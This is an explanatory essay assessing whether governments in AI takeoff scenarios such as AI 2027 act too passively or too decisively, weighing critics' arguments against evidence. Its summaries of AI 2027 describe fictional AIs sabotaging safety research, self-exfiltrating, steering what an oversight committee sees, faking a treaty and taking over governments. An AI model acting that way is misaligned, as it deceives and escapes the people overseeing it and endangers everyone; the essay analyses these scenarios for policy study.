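# Are governments in AI takeoff scenarios too passive or too decisive? The criticisms and the evidence

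## What takeoff scenarios are and why their governments are disputed

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It usually ends with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A takeoff scenario is a step-by-step story of such a period, describing which company builds what in which month, who finds out, and what the President does about it. For instance, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival through a takeoff that lasts most of a year. Governments have large parts in these stories, and many readers find their behavior implausible. Some think the governments are too passive, while others think they act too quickly and competently.

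How much a government could do depends on how long a takeoff lasts, and writers measure that from different starting points. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson measured from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, start later, with an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and in many copies. They expect superintelligence about a year after that.

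### Why automated research might make a takeoff fast

The case for a fast takeoff depends on a feedback loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

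The modern version, as Chan, Winter and colleagues set it out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), starts with AI systems taking over a growing share of an AI company's research and development (R&D). This in effect gives the company a larger and faster staff, which builds better AI systems that enlarge the staff further. Software matters most here, because a company can put a better program to work almost at once, while a better chip usually takes years to design and manufacture. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

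Several things work against this feedback loop. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and training a large model can take three months or more no matter how capable the researchers are. Whether the loop can overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though for two of them the range of plausible values extends below 1. They also give an example based on the averages, which assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows it down. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so after about a year and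 a half progress is ten times faster than today.

Tadepalli (2026) drops the assumption of full automation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In this model, AI must learn to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to humans will hold up everything else. It must also do each task with less computing power, or a fixed stock of computers will be spread over too much work. Tadepalli ran simulations across the plausible parameter values, and 49% of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. Ord adds a constraint that most such models leave out, which is the time each round of AI improving AI takes. The most extreme kinds of growth require that time to shrink towards zero, but at some point it will stop shrinking.

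### What the progress multiplier measures

Scenario writers need a figure for how much AI is speeding up research at a given moment. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. At 10, a year's worth of progress takes a little over five weeks.

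The multiplier measures only progress in algorithms, the methods that get more out of the same computers. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit algorithms with about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which grows at its normal rate in their scenario, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole only about five times faster. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers. If they would have exhausted a line of improvement after five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it after 18 to 37 days, and progress there would then stop.

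Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier to each of four milestones. For their dates, they assume that the first milestone falls in March 2027 and that the computing power for training stays fixed.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Median date | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | March 2027 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | July 2027 | 19 years |
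| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | November 2027 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | April 2028 | |

The last column adds up to more than a century of human research, and the forecast fits it into thirteen months. These estimates are rough. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they relied heavily on intuition. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, later released the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, in large part because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point.

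There is now at least one outside measurement of a real company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's main result is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. This figure is not interchangeable with the multiplier, because it compares Anthropic with its own past, while the multiplier compares a company with a hypothetical version of itself that has no AI help. What the doubling means for a takeoff depends on whether the faster progress speeds up later progress. If it does, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation leads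 to superintelligence within a year.

### The two objections

The passivity objection is that governments in a scenario do less than real ones would. People who see a disaster coming usually act against it. Stefan Schubert calls the habit of leaving those actions out of a forecast sleepwalk bias, and it makes the disaster look more likely than it is.

The decisiveness objection is that a scenario's governments act faster, more coherently or more wisely than real ones would. In practice, agencies, courts, legislators and company lawyers can each delay a measure or turn it into something else.

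A single scenario can earn both complaints, if its President ignores the problem for a year and then solves it in a week.

### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

Whether either objection counts against a scenario depends on what its author was trying to do. Some scenarios are forecasts of roughly how the author thinks events will probably go. Others are warnings about what could happen if nobody prevents it. Still others are recommendations, which show a government doing what the author thinks it should do.

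Suppose that in some scenario the White House learns in March that a company has automated its research, and does nothing until September. If the scenario is a forecast, the delay is a claim about how presidents behave, and evidence that presidents usually respond sooner would count against it. If the scenario is a warning, the delay may be there to persuade the White House to act sooner. A critic who answers that a real president would act has then not found a mistake, unless the author also said that inaction was likely. If the scenario recommends a course of action, its author is unlikely to prescribe a six-month delay at home, but might rely on one abroad without saying so. That would be a serious flaw if the plan for Washington worked only as long as Beijing did nothing.

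Suppose a scenario has the White House take control of every leading AI company within a week. If the scenario is a forecast, its author has to show that a government would do this. If it is a recommendation, the author has to show instead that a government could do it and that the other players would not wreck the plan, since it would be pointless to recommend only what governments were going to do anyway. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* offers a test for this, the question "Is the world in equilibrium?" An author should check whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, and explain any case where one is not. If the scenario is a warning, the government's swift action may itself be the danger. Chan and colleagues worry that badly designed powers over AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favorite.

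Authors sometimes combine kinds of scenario, and readers can mistake one kind for another. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave *AI 2027* two endings, and wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome. That ending looks like advice, though they insist that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" but an attempt at accurate prediction. They also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future, which is what people who issue warnings want.

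Another difficulty is that a forecast written as a story has to follow one path. As AI Futures Project concedes, nobody can gracefully write that the United States nationalizes AI "with 38% probability". Showing that a government might have acted differently is therefore a weak criticism, since the forecaster probably agrees. A critic needs to show that the chosen path is much less likely than the forecaster thinks.

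### Knowing, deciding and carrying out

A government may fail to act because it does not know what is happening, because it knows but chooses not to act, or because it decides to act but cannot carry out the decision. The third failure is a lack of state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

AI research is harder for governments to track than most things they monitor. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover that use or do not specify what companies must report. METR had unusual access to Anthropic but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, so a government that relied on published reports would know less than METR's researchers did.

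An official who understands the situation perfectly may still prefer to wait, because a pause costs money or because a rival country might not pause. A government that has firmly decided to act can also lack the means to do so. AI Futures Project encountered this problem while drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to halt development. A robust agreement would be much harder without ways to verify it, and much of the technology for verification did not exist. AI Futures Project therefore added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story.

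Critics often attack one of these and cite evidence about another. Someone might argue that no President would ever take over an AI company, and point to the years that federal agencies need to buy software. But slow purchasing is evidence about how agencies carry out decisions, and a President can order something that the agencies then bungle. Or someone might argue that governments would certainly step in, and quote ministers' speeches about the risks of AI. The speeches show that the ministers know about the risks, but give little evidence of what they would give up to address them.

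### Two questions for every criticism

Some criticisms of how a scenario portrays governments are based on evidence about governments, while others are based on a different view of AI from the scenario's, though critics often don't say so. Two questions help to tell these criticisms apart.

1. Does the criticism cite evidence of what states have done?
2. Would it still hold if AI moved as fast as the scenario says?

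A law, an order, a seizure or a response to an earlier emergency is enough for the first requirement if it bears on the disputed part of the problem. A feeling that politicians would surely act in time, or that they never do anything, is not enough.

To illustrate the second, suppose a government's response lag, the time from a visible warning to a measure that takes effect, is six months. At a multiplier of 1.5, the leading company makes nine months' worth of algorithmic progress in that time. At a multiplier of 10, it makes five years' worth, and the measure may address systems that are no longer the problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the central part of their scenario, the months of 2027 in which AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outclassing all humans at everything, could run up to five times slower or faster. It could therefore last anywhere from about ten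 weeks to about five years, and five years is long enough for a legislature to pass a law.

A criticism that fails the second question may still be right, because AI may progress more slowly than the scenario assumes. But then the disagreement is about AI, and the history of governments can't settle it. Speed also affects the two objections differently, because a passive government is easier to believe in, and a decisive one harder, when it has ten weeks to act instead of five years. Preparation could change that, since a government that had worked out its measures in advance would not need the six months. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare this way and activate the measures as the evidence comes in, because they expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking.

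## What the US and Chinese governments do in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the leading American company in their scenario OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain's models run from Agent-0 in 2025 to Agent-5 in November 2027, and each new model does more of the research behind the next one. Most of the agencies and laws in the story are real, so readers can compare its governments with actual ones.

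### From mid-2026 to August 2027

The Chinese government acts first, in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies, begins to nationalize Chinese AI research. The companies start by sharing ideas, and over the next year their best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. The state gives the collective a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends most new chips there.

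The US government starts out as a customer. In late 2026 the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The contract carries a high-priority rating, but bureaucracy and the procurement process still slow the department's adoption of the models.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The company's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there. OpenBrain doesn't release the model. Only 50 US officials know everything it can do, though Chinese spies inside OpenBrain know too. AI 2027 places 15 of the officials in the White House, 10 each in the Departments of Defense and Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and 5 in the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government.

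The President faces his first big decision in February, after OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer's memo gives him options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers, who are tech industry leaders, tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He holds off, and only adds security requirements to the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain.

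These come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to the Tianwan site and cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

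In May the President and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. They agree that human-level AI is probably imminent but disagree about what that implies, so for now they concentrate on secrecy. Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must have a security clearance within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, who might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only deployment outside the company, so the institute learns nothing.

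In July the trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has the President's support. It releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. An outside evaluator has already retrained Agent-3-mini on biological weapons data and found that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. Users can't easily misuse it while it stays on OpenBrain's servers, but the government believes that terrorists who got the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. AI 2027 describes no attempt by officials to stop the release.

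August is the busiest month. AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times faster, and defense officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenseless. The White House tightens controls on chip exports, orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further, and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also gives the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, limited access to Agent-3.

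US officials also make contingency plans. One would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private production for national defense, to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. The Pentagon draws up plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centers. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control, which officials think is unlikely. It agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats study what an arms control treaty might look like. China wants one because it is losing, but Washington prefers to increase its lead, so China's overtures fail.

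### The Oversight Committee and the two endings

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research and is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those they tried to give it. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders hold summits demanding a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

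The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, who manage the project together. The White House also considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The committee then must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind. The scenario splits here into two endings, each beginning with a 6–4 vote.

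| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | The committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain later shuts Agent-4 off |
| November 2027 | The President turns down a pause treaty, though China offers unprecedented concessions | The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five rival American projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
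| Winter 2027–28 | Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 for advice | The two countries fail to agree on a slowdown, and the President chooses to race |
| Deal with China | 2029, when two misaligned AIs arrange a sham | July 2028, when the two countries' AIs bargain directly |
| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 | Humans keep control, and a US-dominated world government forms |

In the race ending, Agent-5 offers to help win the arms race against China, and the committee is "jubilant." China asks for a pause and most Americans favor negotiating, but the President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask, "Why stop when we are winning?"

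The government is more forceful in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain loses its lead while it builds safer models, and the President wants more computing power to regain it. He can get the computing power within weeks because the heads of the rival companies cooperate. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they join the leadership of the merged project.

Even here, the President risks war. In February 2028 he asks the new model, Safer-3, for strategic advice. It says he can hold back, race hard or make a deal, and warns that racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear war. He chooses to race anyway, hoping that China won't fight, or that he can make a deal before a war turns nuclear.

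### A busy government with one main aim

The US government can fairly be called passive about the danger of AI getting out of control, but not in general. Between February and August 2027, it carries out or plans ten measures to protect OpenBrain's secrets, weaken DeepCent or otherwise strengthen America against China. Only two, the shutdown system and the treaty study, address the danger of AI getting out of control.

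In AI 2027, the US government responds faster to the theft of an AI than to a warning about what the AI could do. The White House reacts to the theft of Agent-2 within the month. The safety team finds in January that Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own, but officials don't agree on a shutdown system until August.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons for this imbalance. The theft is obviously a hostile act, while the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and some researchers and executives dispute it. DeepCent is also two months behind, so slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. People in the room consider both ideas extreme.

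In May 2027, most of the government also still underestimates the pace of AI progress, partly because few people have seen the newest models and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. Real officials may be better informed. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* itself, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), though that doesn't mean he will act on its warning.

In the race ending, Agent-5 adds to the problem by choosing what evidence the committee sees. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, rather than superhumanly persuasive. The committee already wants to believe the model is safe, and nothing has visibly gone wrong. If they are right, the government's complacency depends more on ordinary politics than on what AI can do. They base their picture of that politics partly on about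 25 tabletop exercises.

### Congress and the courts

Almost every official decision in the story belongs to the President or his staff. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them." In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues ask why Congress and the courts couldn't, and answer: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." (POTUS is the President.)

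That answer makes several claims about legislators, which need different evidence. The claim that they are out of the loop is about what they know, and the claim that they are divided or deferential is about what they want. Only the claim that they are too slow depends on how fast AI moves. The footnote gives no examples for any of these claims.

Being out of the loop only partly explains why Congress does so little in AI 2027. After the leak in October 2027, Congress knows more, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. But Congress doesn't pass a law that restrains OpenBrain in either ending, though it approves a few payments for displaced workers in the slowdown ending. Slowness could explain this in October, when OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It is a weaker explanation for the months before, when Congress could have required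 companies to report what they had built.

In reality, Congress ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the committee is made up of senior defense officials who must forecast AI progress, track adversaries and plan for AI that could do most jobs requiring human thought. This counts against the idea that Congress is uninformed, at least about where AI might be heading.

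The law is weaker evidence that Congress could act in time. The committee can plan and develop policy for the Pentagon, which is very different from stopping a company. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). That is thirteen months after the law passed, while AI in the race ending goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months. The best test of the courts so far is Anthropic's litigation against the Pentagon in 2026.

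### Governments as bit players

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed *AI 2027* in his newsletter Import AI. He liked it very much and thought that much of it would probably come true, but he was struck by how little governments had to do with inventing the technology. In his reading, they mostly helped the companies build infrastructure, added security and eventually negotiated treaties. Given the stakes, he found their "bit-player status" to be "ahistorical and bizarre."

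Clark also wrote that the small role of governments "makes sense." He seems to have been worried that the scenario was right, though people often quote this kind of remark as a criticism of it.

His summary of the plot is accurate about invention but omits the cyberattacks, the wiretaps and the plan to seize data centers. By October 2027, American officials are helping to manage OpenBrain. The summary fits China even less well. The Chinese state takes control of the country's AI research more than a year before the White House sets up its committee, and it also steals the best American model.

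"Ahistorical" is a claim about how states behave, but Clark gave no examples. The obvious one is nuclear weapons, which governments built themselves. But that comparison doesn't show what a government does when private companies already have the researchers, the computers and a working product. A President who then relies on the companies and worries that intervening would ruin their progress is at least believable. Clark's complaint still needs evidence, though it doesn't depend on a slower takeoff, since he didn't dispute the scenario's speed.

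A later appeal by AI companies' own staff gives the scenario some support. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a letter asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The training company Enterprise DNA says that Clark signed the letter and that it asked the government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The signatories evidently thought the government was not yet doing enough.

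### Great powers and a decisive advantage

*Inference Magazine*'s *Review: AI 2027* makes a more specific objection, calling the scene with the jubilant committee "extremely unrealistic" because it ignores how great powers think about strategic stability. Two nuclear powers have a stable relationship when neither believes it could gain by striking first. Each can then tolerate the other's weapons, since an attack would bring devastating retaliation.

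A decisive lead in AI could break that balance. If American AI became good enough to find China's missile submarines or disable its command systems, China might have to choose between using its weapons soon and losing them. The US government would know this, and would have reason to fear its own success. China might act even if it only believed that America was about to get such a lead. The reviewer therefore writes that nobody would be "jubilant," and expects both sides to want ways of verifying each other's capabilities.

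The reviewer cites Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, a classic work on deterrence, and Bertrand Russell in support. When only the United States had the atomic bomb, Russell argued that it should threaten or even start a war before the Soviet Union could build one, and then create a world government. The reviewer gives this as an example of terrible advice. The United States did not follow it, despite having a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, which is some evidence about how states behave. But Russell, a brilliant man who had thought hard about the problem, reached much the same conclusion as the President in *AI 2027*.

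The scenario is closer to the reviewer's view than his criticism suggests. As the theory of strategic stability predicts, China's leader understands that American AI could bring down his government, and he offers concessions. In the slowdown ending, China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, and the President knows that racing is dangerous when he decides to race. The part of the scenario that needs defending is the Americans' decision to gamble even though they see the danger.

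There are two good replies to this criticism. First, the jubilant committee consists partly of company executives, and Agent-5 controls much of what the committee hears. The evidence about Cold War leaders concerns people whose advisers at least wanted their country to survive. Second, leaders can want stability and still fail to get it. One commenter on the review agreed that leaders wouldn't be so cavalier, but thought the real risk was misunderstanding between the two sides.

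Events in 2026 also make the failed overtures look plausible. In July, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States meanwhile was relying on executive power and corporate plans, "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote," according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the new body as part of China's effort to build an alternative structure for governing AI. These events show that the United States can decline to join China's efforts when the stakes are lower, though a President might respond differently to a frightened rival offering major concessions.

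The argument about strategic stability draws on the behavior of states, though rather generally, and it would still apply in a fast takeoff, since a rapid shift in power might be even more frightening than a slow one. But the reviewer also disputes the speed. He thinks superhuman coders would make research somewhere between 20% and three times faster, compared with the scenario's fivefold speedup, because AI companies are short of computing power for experiments. He also doubts that AI will give any country a decisive advantage.

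Those doubts affect his other complaint, that America's allies know so little. He calls this "a Bay Area bubble view" and expects AI companies to release their best models because they need the revenue to pay for research, which would let allies see the progress for themselves. His argument is mainly a prediction about the AI business, and he admits it is hard to judge the diplomacy of a takeoff he doesn't expect.

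### Defenses that stand still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that *AI 2027* makes the whole world too passive. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he says the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet even in the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect cures for cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin thinks a world with those cures could also protect itself against the biological weapons that kill nearly everyone in 2030.

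Buterin suggests that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Immediate testing and quarantine might cut it by another factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together these would reduce the spread by a factor of about 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles. Constant monitoring for unknown viruses would make a secret release difficult. The defenses wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that was likely to partly fail.

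He is similarly optimistic about hacking and persuasion. If everyone has access to AI that finds bugs, developers can fix the bugs before attackers find them. A personal AI loyal to its user could also help them resist manipulation by a more powerful AI.

As Buterin himself says, these defenses need somebody independent to run them. The leading AI must not control every local authority, be able to hack every defense at once, or control what everybody hears. By 2030 in the race ending, those conditions no longer hold. The United States and China have both replaced their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which has captured governments and the media, so nobody is left who would install defenses such as air filters against it.

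The government also has the capacity to install air filters on a large scale, since factories in special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. It doesn't install them because its leaders trust the AI that later betrays them.

Buterin's objection is therefore most useful for the period before 2029, when independent defenders could still exist. They would need AI not much weaker than the leader's, which would be difficult in *AI 2027* because OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, and he wants governments to prevent this by spreading the technology. But more competition would not necessarily make companies more careful. In a later variant of the scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, three American companies share the lead.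 The White House puts security staff in all of them, and they keep racing because any that slowed down would lose to the others.

Buterin cites evidence about technology but almost none about what states do. His one observation about governments is that many public services still run on pen and paper, which makes quick defenses seem less likely. He leaves the debate about speed aside, but accepts that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timeline. He also says his arguments become stronger the longer a takeoff is delayed, so they would be weakest in the scenario he is criticizing.

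### The miracles in the slowdown ending

Max Harms thinks governments in *AI 2027* behave too well. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He expects events to move only slightly more slowly than in the scenario. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles."

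Harms doesn't see why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. Both are used to managing people, and he expects them to respond to a disobedient AI by asking for better oversight, when it might need a completely different design. He also expects cooperation to fail. A country that stopped developing AI would fall behind, and if both stopped, people who wanted to continue would take the models elsewhere. Each government would probably cheat in secret. He finds it hard to believe that an administration with control of superintelligence would allow a nearly fair election in 2028.

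Some of the criticism assumes a more cooperative story than the one in AI 2027. Human diplomats fail in the slowdown ending too. They discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but the two countries agree on nothing, and peace comes only after the AIs negotiate it.

Harms's criticism is stronger on American politics, because the ending depends on a series of fortunate decisions. The committee has to vote the right way by a narrow margin. Five companies have to give up their AI projects within about a month, without going to court. Then the President, his allies and a group of ambitious executives have to share control of the most powerful technology in the world without any of them seizing it. Each of these could happen, but it seems unlikely that all of them would.

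Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept the decisiveness objection to the slowdown ending. They say that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers can align AI, and that it depends on luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles." They wrote it by asking how humans could most plausibly stay in control from October 2027 onwards, not what would probably happen. A co-author was just as open about a 2026 follow-up, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat." The objection is therefore weaker against the slowdown ending than it would be against a forecast, but anyone who treats that ending as a plan has to explain how the good luck would come about.

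Harms also doubts earlier parts of the story, where his criticisms apply to the forecast itself. He is wary of the claim that "China wakes up" in mid-2026. He says societies usually change their minds gradually, and he expects China to be content to follow closely behind the West for a while. He doesn't believe that AI will be Trump's second priority in February 2027, or that Trump will sensibly defer to his advisers over nationalization. He could imagine Trump getting distracted by something else and doing nothing.

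Harms supports these points mostly with his own judgment of people and politics, and cites few cases of what governments have done. But he accepts most of the scenario's speed, so his disagreement is about governments. Some later testimony supports him on the President. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that the Trump administration's AI policy is less predictable because the administration is willing to change course quickly when the President's views shift. He also warned of a gap between policy and implementation, partly because talented people had left the government. An unpredictable President might ignore the February memo, or nationalize OpenBrain the same afternoon with too few capable officials to run it.

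## Two scenarios with decisive governments: Situational Awareness and AI 2040

In *AI 2027*, the President's advisers talk him out of nationalizing the leading AI company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a real government would end up doing something close to it. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, his book-length essay on the race to superintelligence from June 2024, he predicts that the US national security establishment will take charge of advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. Governments do something harder in *AI 2040* (2026), AI Futures Project's second big scenario, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence and keep to the agreement for more than a decade.

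### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act slowly at first and then all at once. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood turns somber as scientists, executives and officials come to agree that superintelligence is close. Frightening events help persuade them, which might include an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or Americans learning that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI companies. By 2028 at the latest, the Project is under way. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the companies merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Superintelligence follows by 2030.

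The Project need not involve formal nationalization. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. Allowing for these arrangements makes the forecast more believable but harder to refute, since a large enough defense contract could count as the Project.

Most of the chapter explains why the government is needed. Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company can stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its models, and that no chief executive should command a technology that could overthrow the state. He also expects competing startups to find it hard to slow down when their safety tests give unclear results. He considers regulation too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.

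He says that his main claim is descriptive, but these are mostly reasons why a government should step in, and governments often fail to do what they should. To argue that the government will step in, he assumes that officials will see the matter as he does once the facts are clear, and he cites two precedents.

### The Manhattan Project

The first precedent is the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt received it in October and soon set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. As Aschenbrenner recounts, little happened at first. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, waited months for $6,000 (about $135,000 today), and the committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. The full-scale effort began in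 December 1941, the Army took over in the summer of 1942, and the first test followed in July 1945.

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt came 28 months before the full-scale effort to build the bomb. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in 13 months. If a government took as long to act on AI as Roosevelt's did on the bomb, it would need a warning more than two years before the takeoff to be ready when it began. Aschenbrenner sees this problem. He treats the Project as inevitable but its timing as uncertain, and worries that the government might step in only after China has stolen the models.

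The atomic bomb may also be the wrong comparison for AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* contrasts it with most military technologies, which go into thousands of products. Governments can keep their weapons secret without controlling the industry that supplies the parts. If AI is "intelligence on tap" for the entire economy, the Pentagon could buy it like everyone else. One of Aschenbrenner's own examples, the B-29 bomber, supports this. It cost more than the Manhattan Project, and Boeing built it as a private contractor.

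Which comparison fits better depends on what AI turns out to do, so this part of the dispute is about AI itself. If a lead of a few months could decide a war, as Aschenbrenner believes, a President would have a strong reason to treat AI like the atomic bomb.

### Covid

Aschenbrenner's second precedent is the response to Covid. In late February 2020, he recalls, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. A few weeks later, much of the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending of more than 10% of GDP.

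The dates mostly support his account. The federal government declared a public health emergency on January 31 and a national emergency on March 13. President Trump signed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, on March 27, eight weeks after the first declaration.

People who find the governments in scenarios too passive can cite the size of this response, which almost nobody would have believed in January, while those who find them too decisive can cite the eight weeks, in which the virus spread across the country. Losing eight weeks would be very damaging in a takeoff. At an AI R&D progress multiplier of 25, the figure for August 2027 in *AI 2027*, a company would make almost four years' worth of algorithmic progress in that time.

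The speed of the pandemic response also varied with the task. Congress could spend trillions quickly because the government already had ways of paying people and firms. Testing for a new virus was harder, and faulty early test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention delayed it by weeks. Governors and mayors, not the President, ordered most of the closures, and a few states never told everyone to stay at home. Taking over AI companies would probably be more like the testing than the payments, because officials would have to secure data centers and judge whether models were safe, and few of them have done either.

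In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a more modest lesson from Covid. Lockdowns, cash handouts and vaccine mandates all looked impossible until the alternative looked worse, so he thinks planning for them in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable. Covid is good evidence that what is politically possible can change quickly, but it doesn't show which measure a frightened government will choose.

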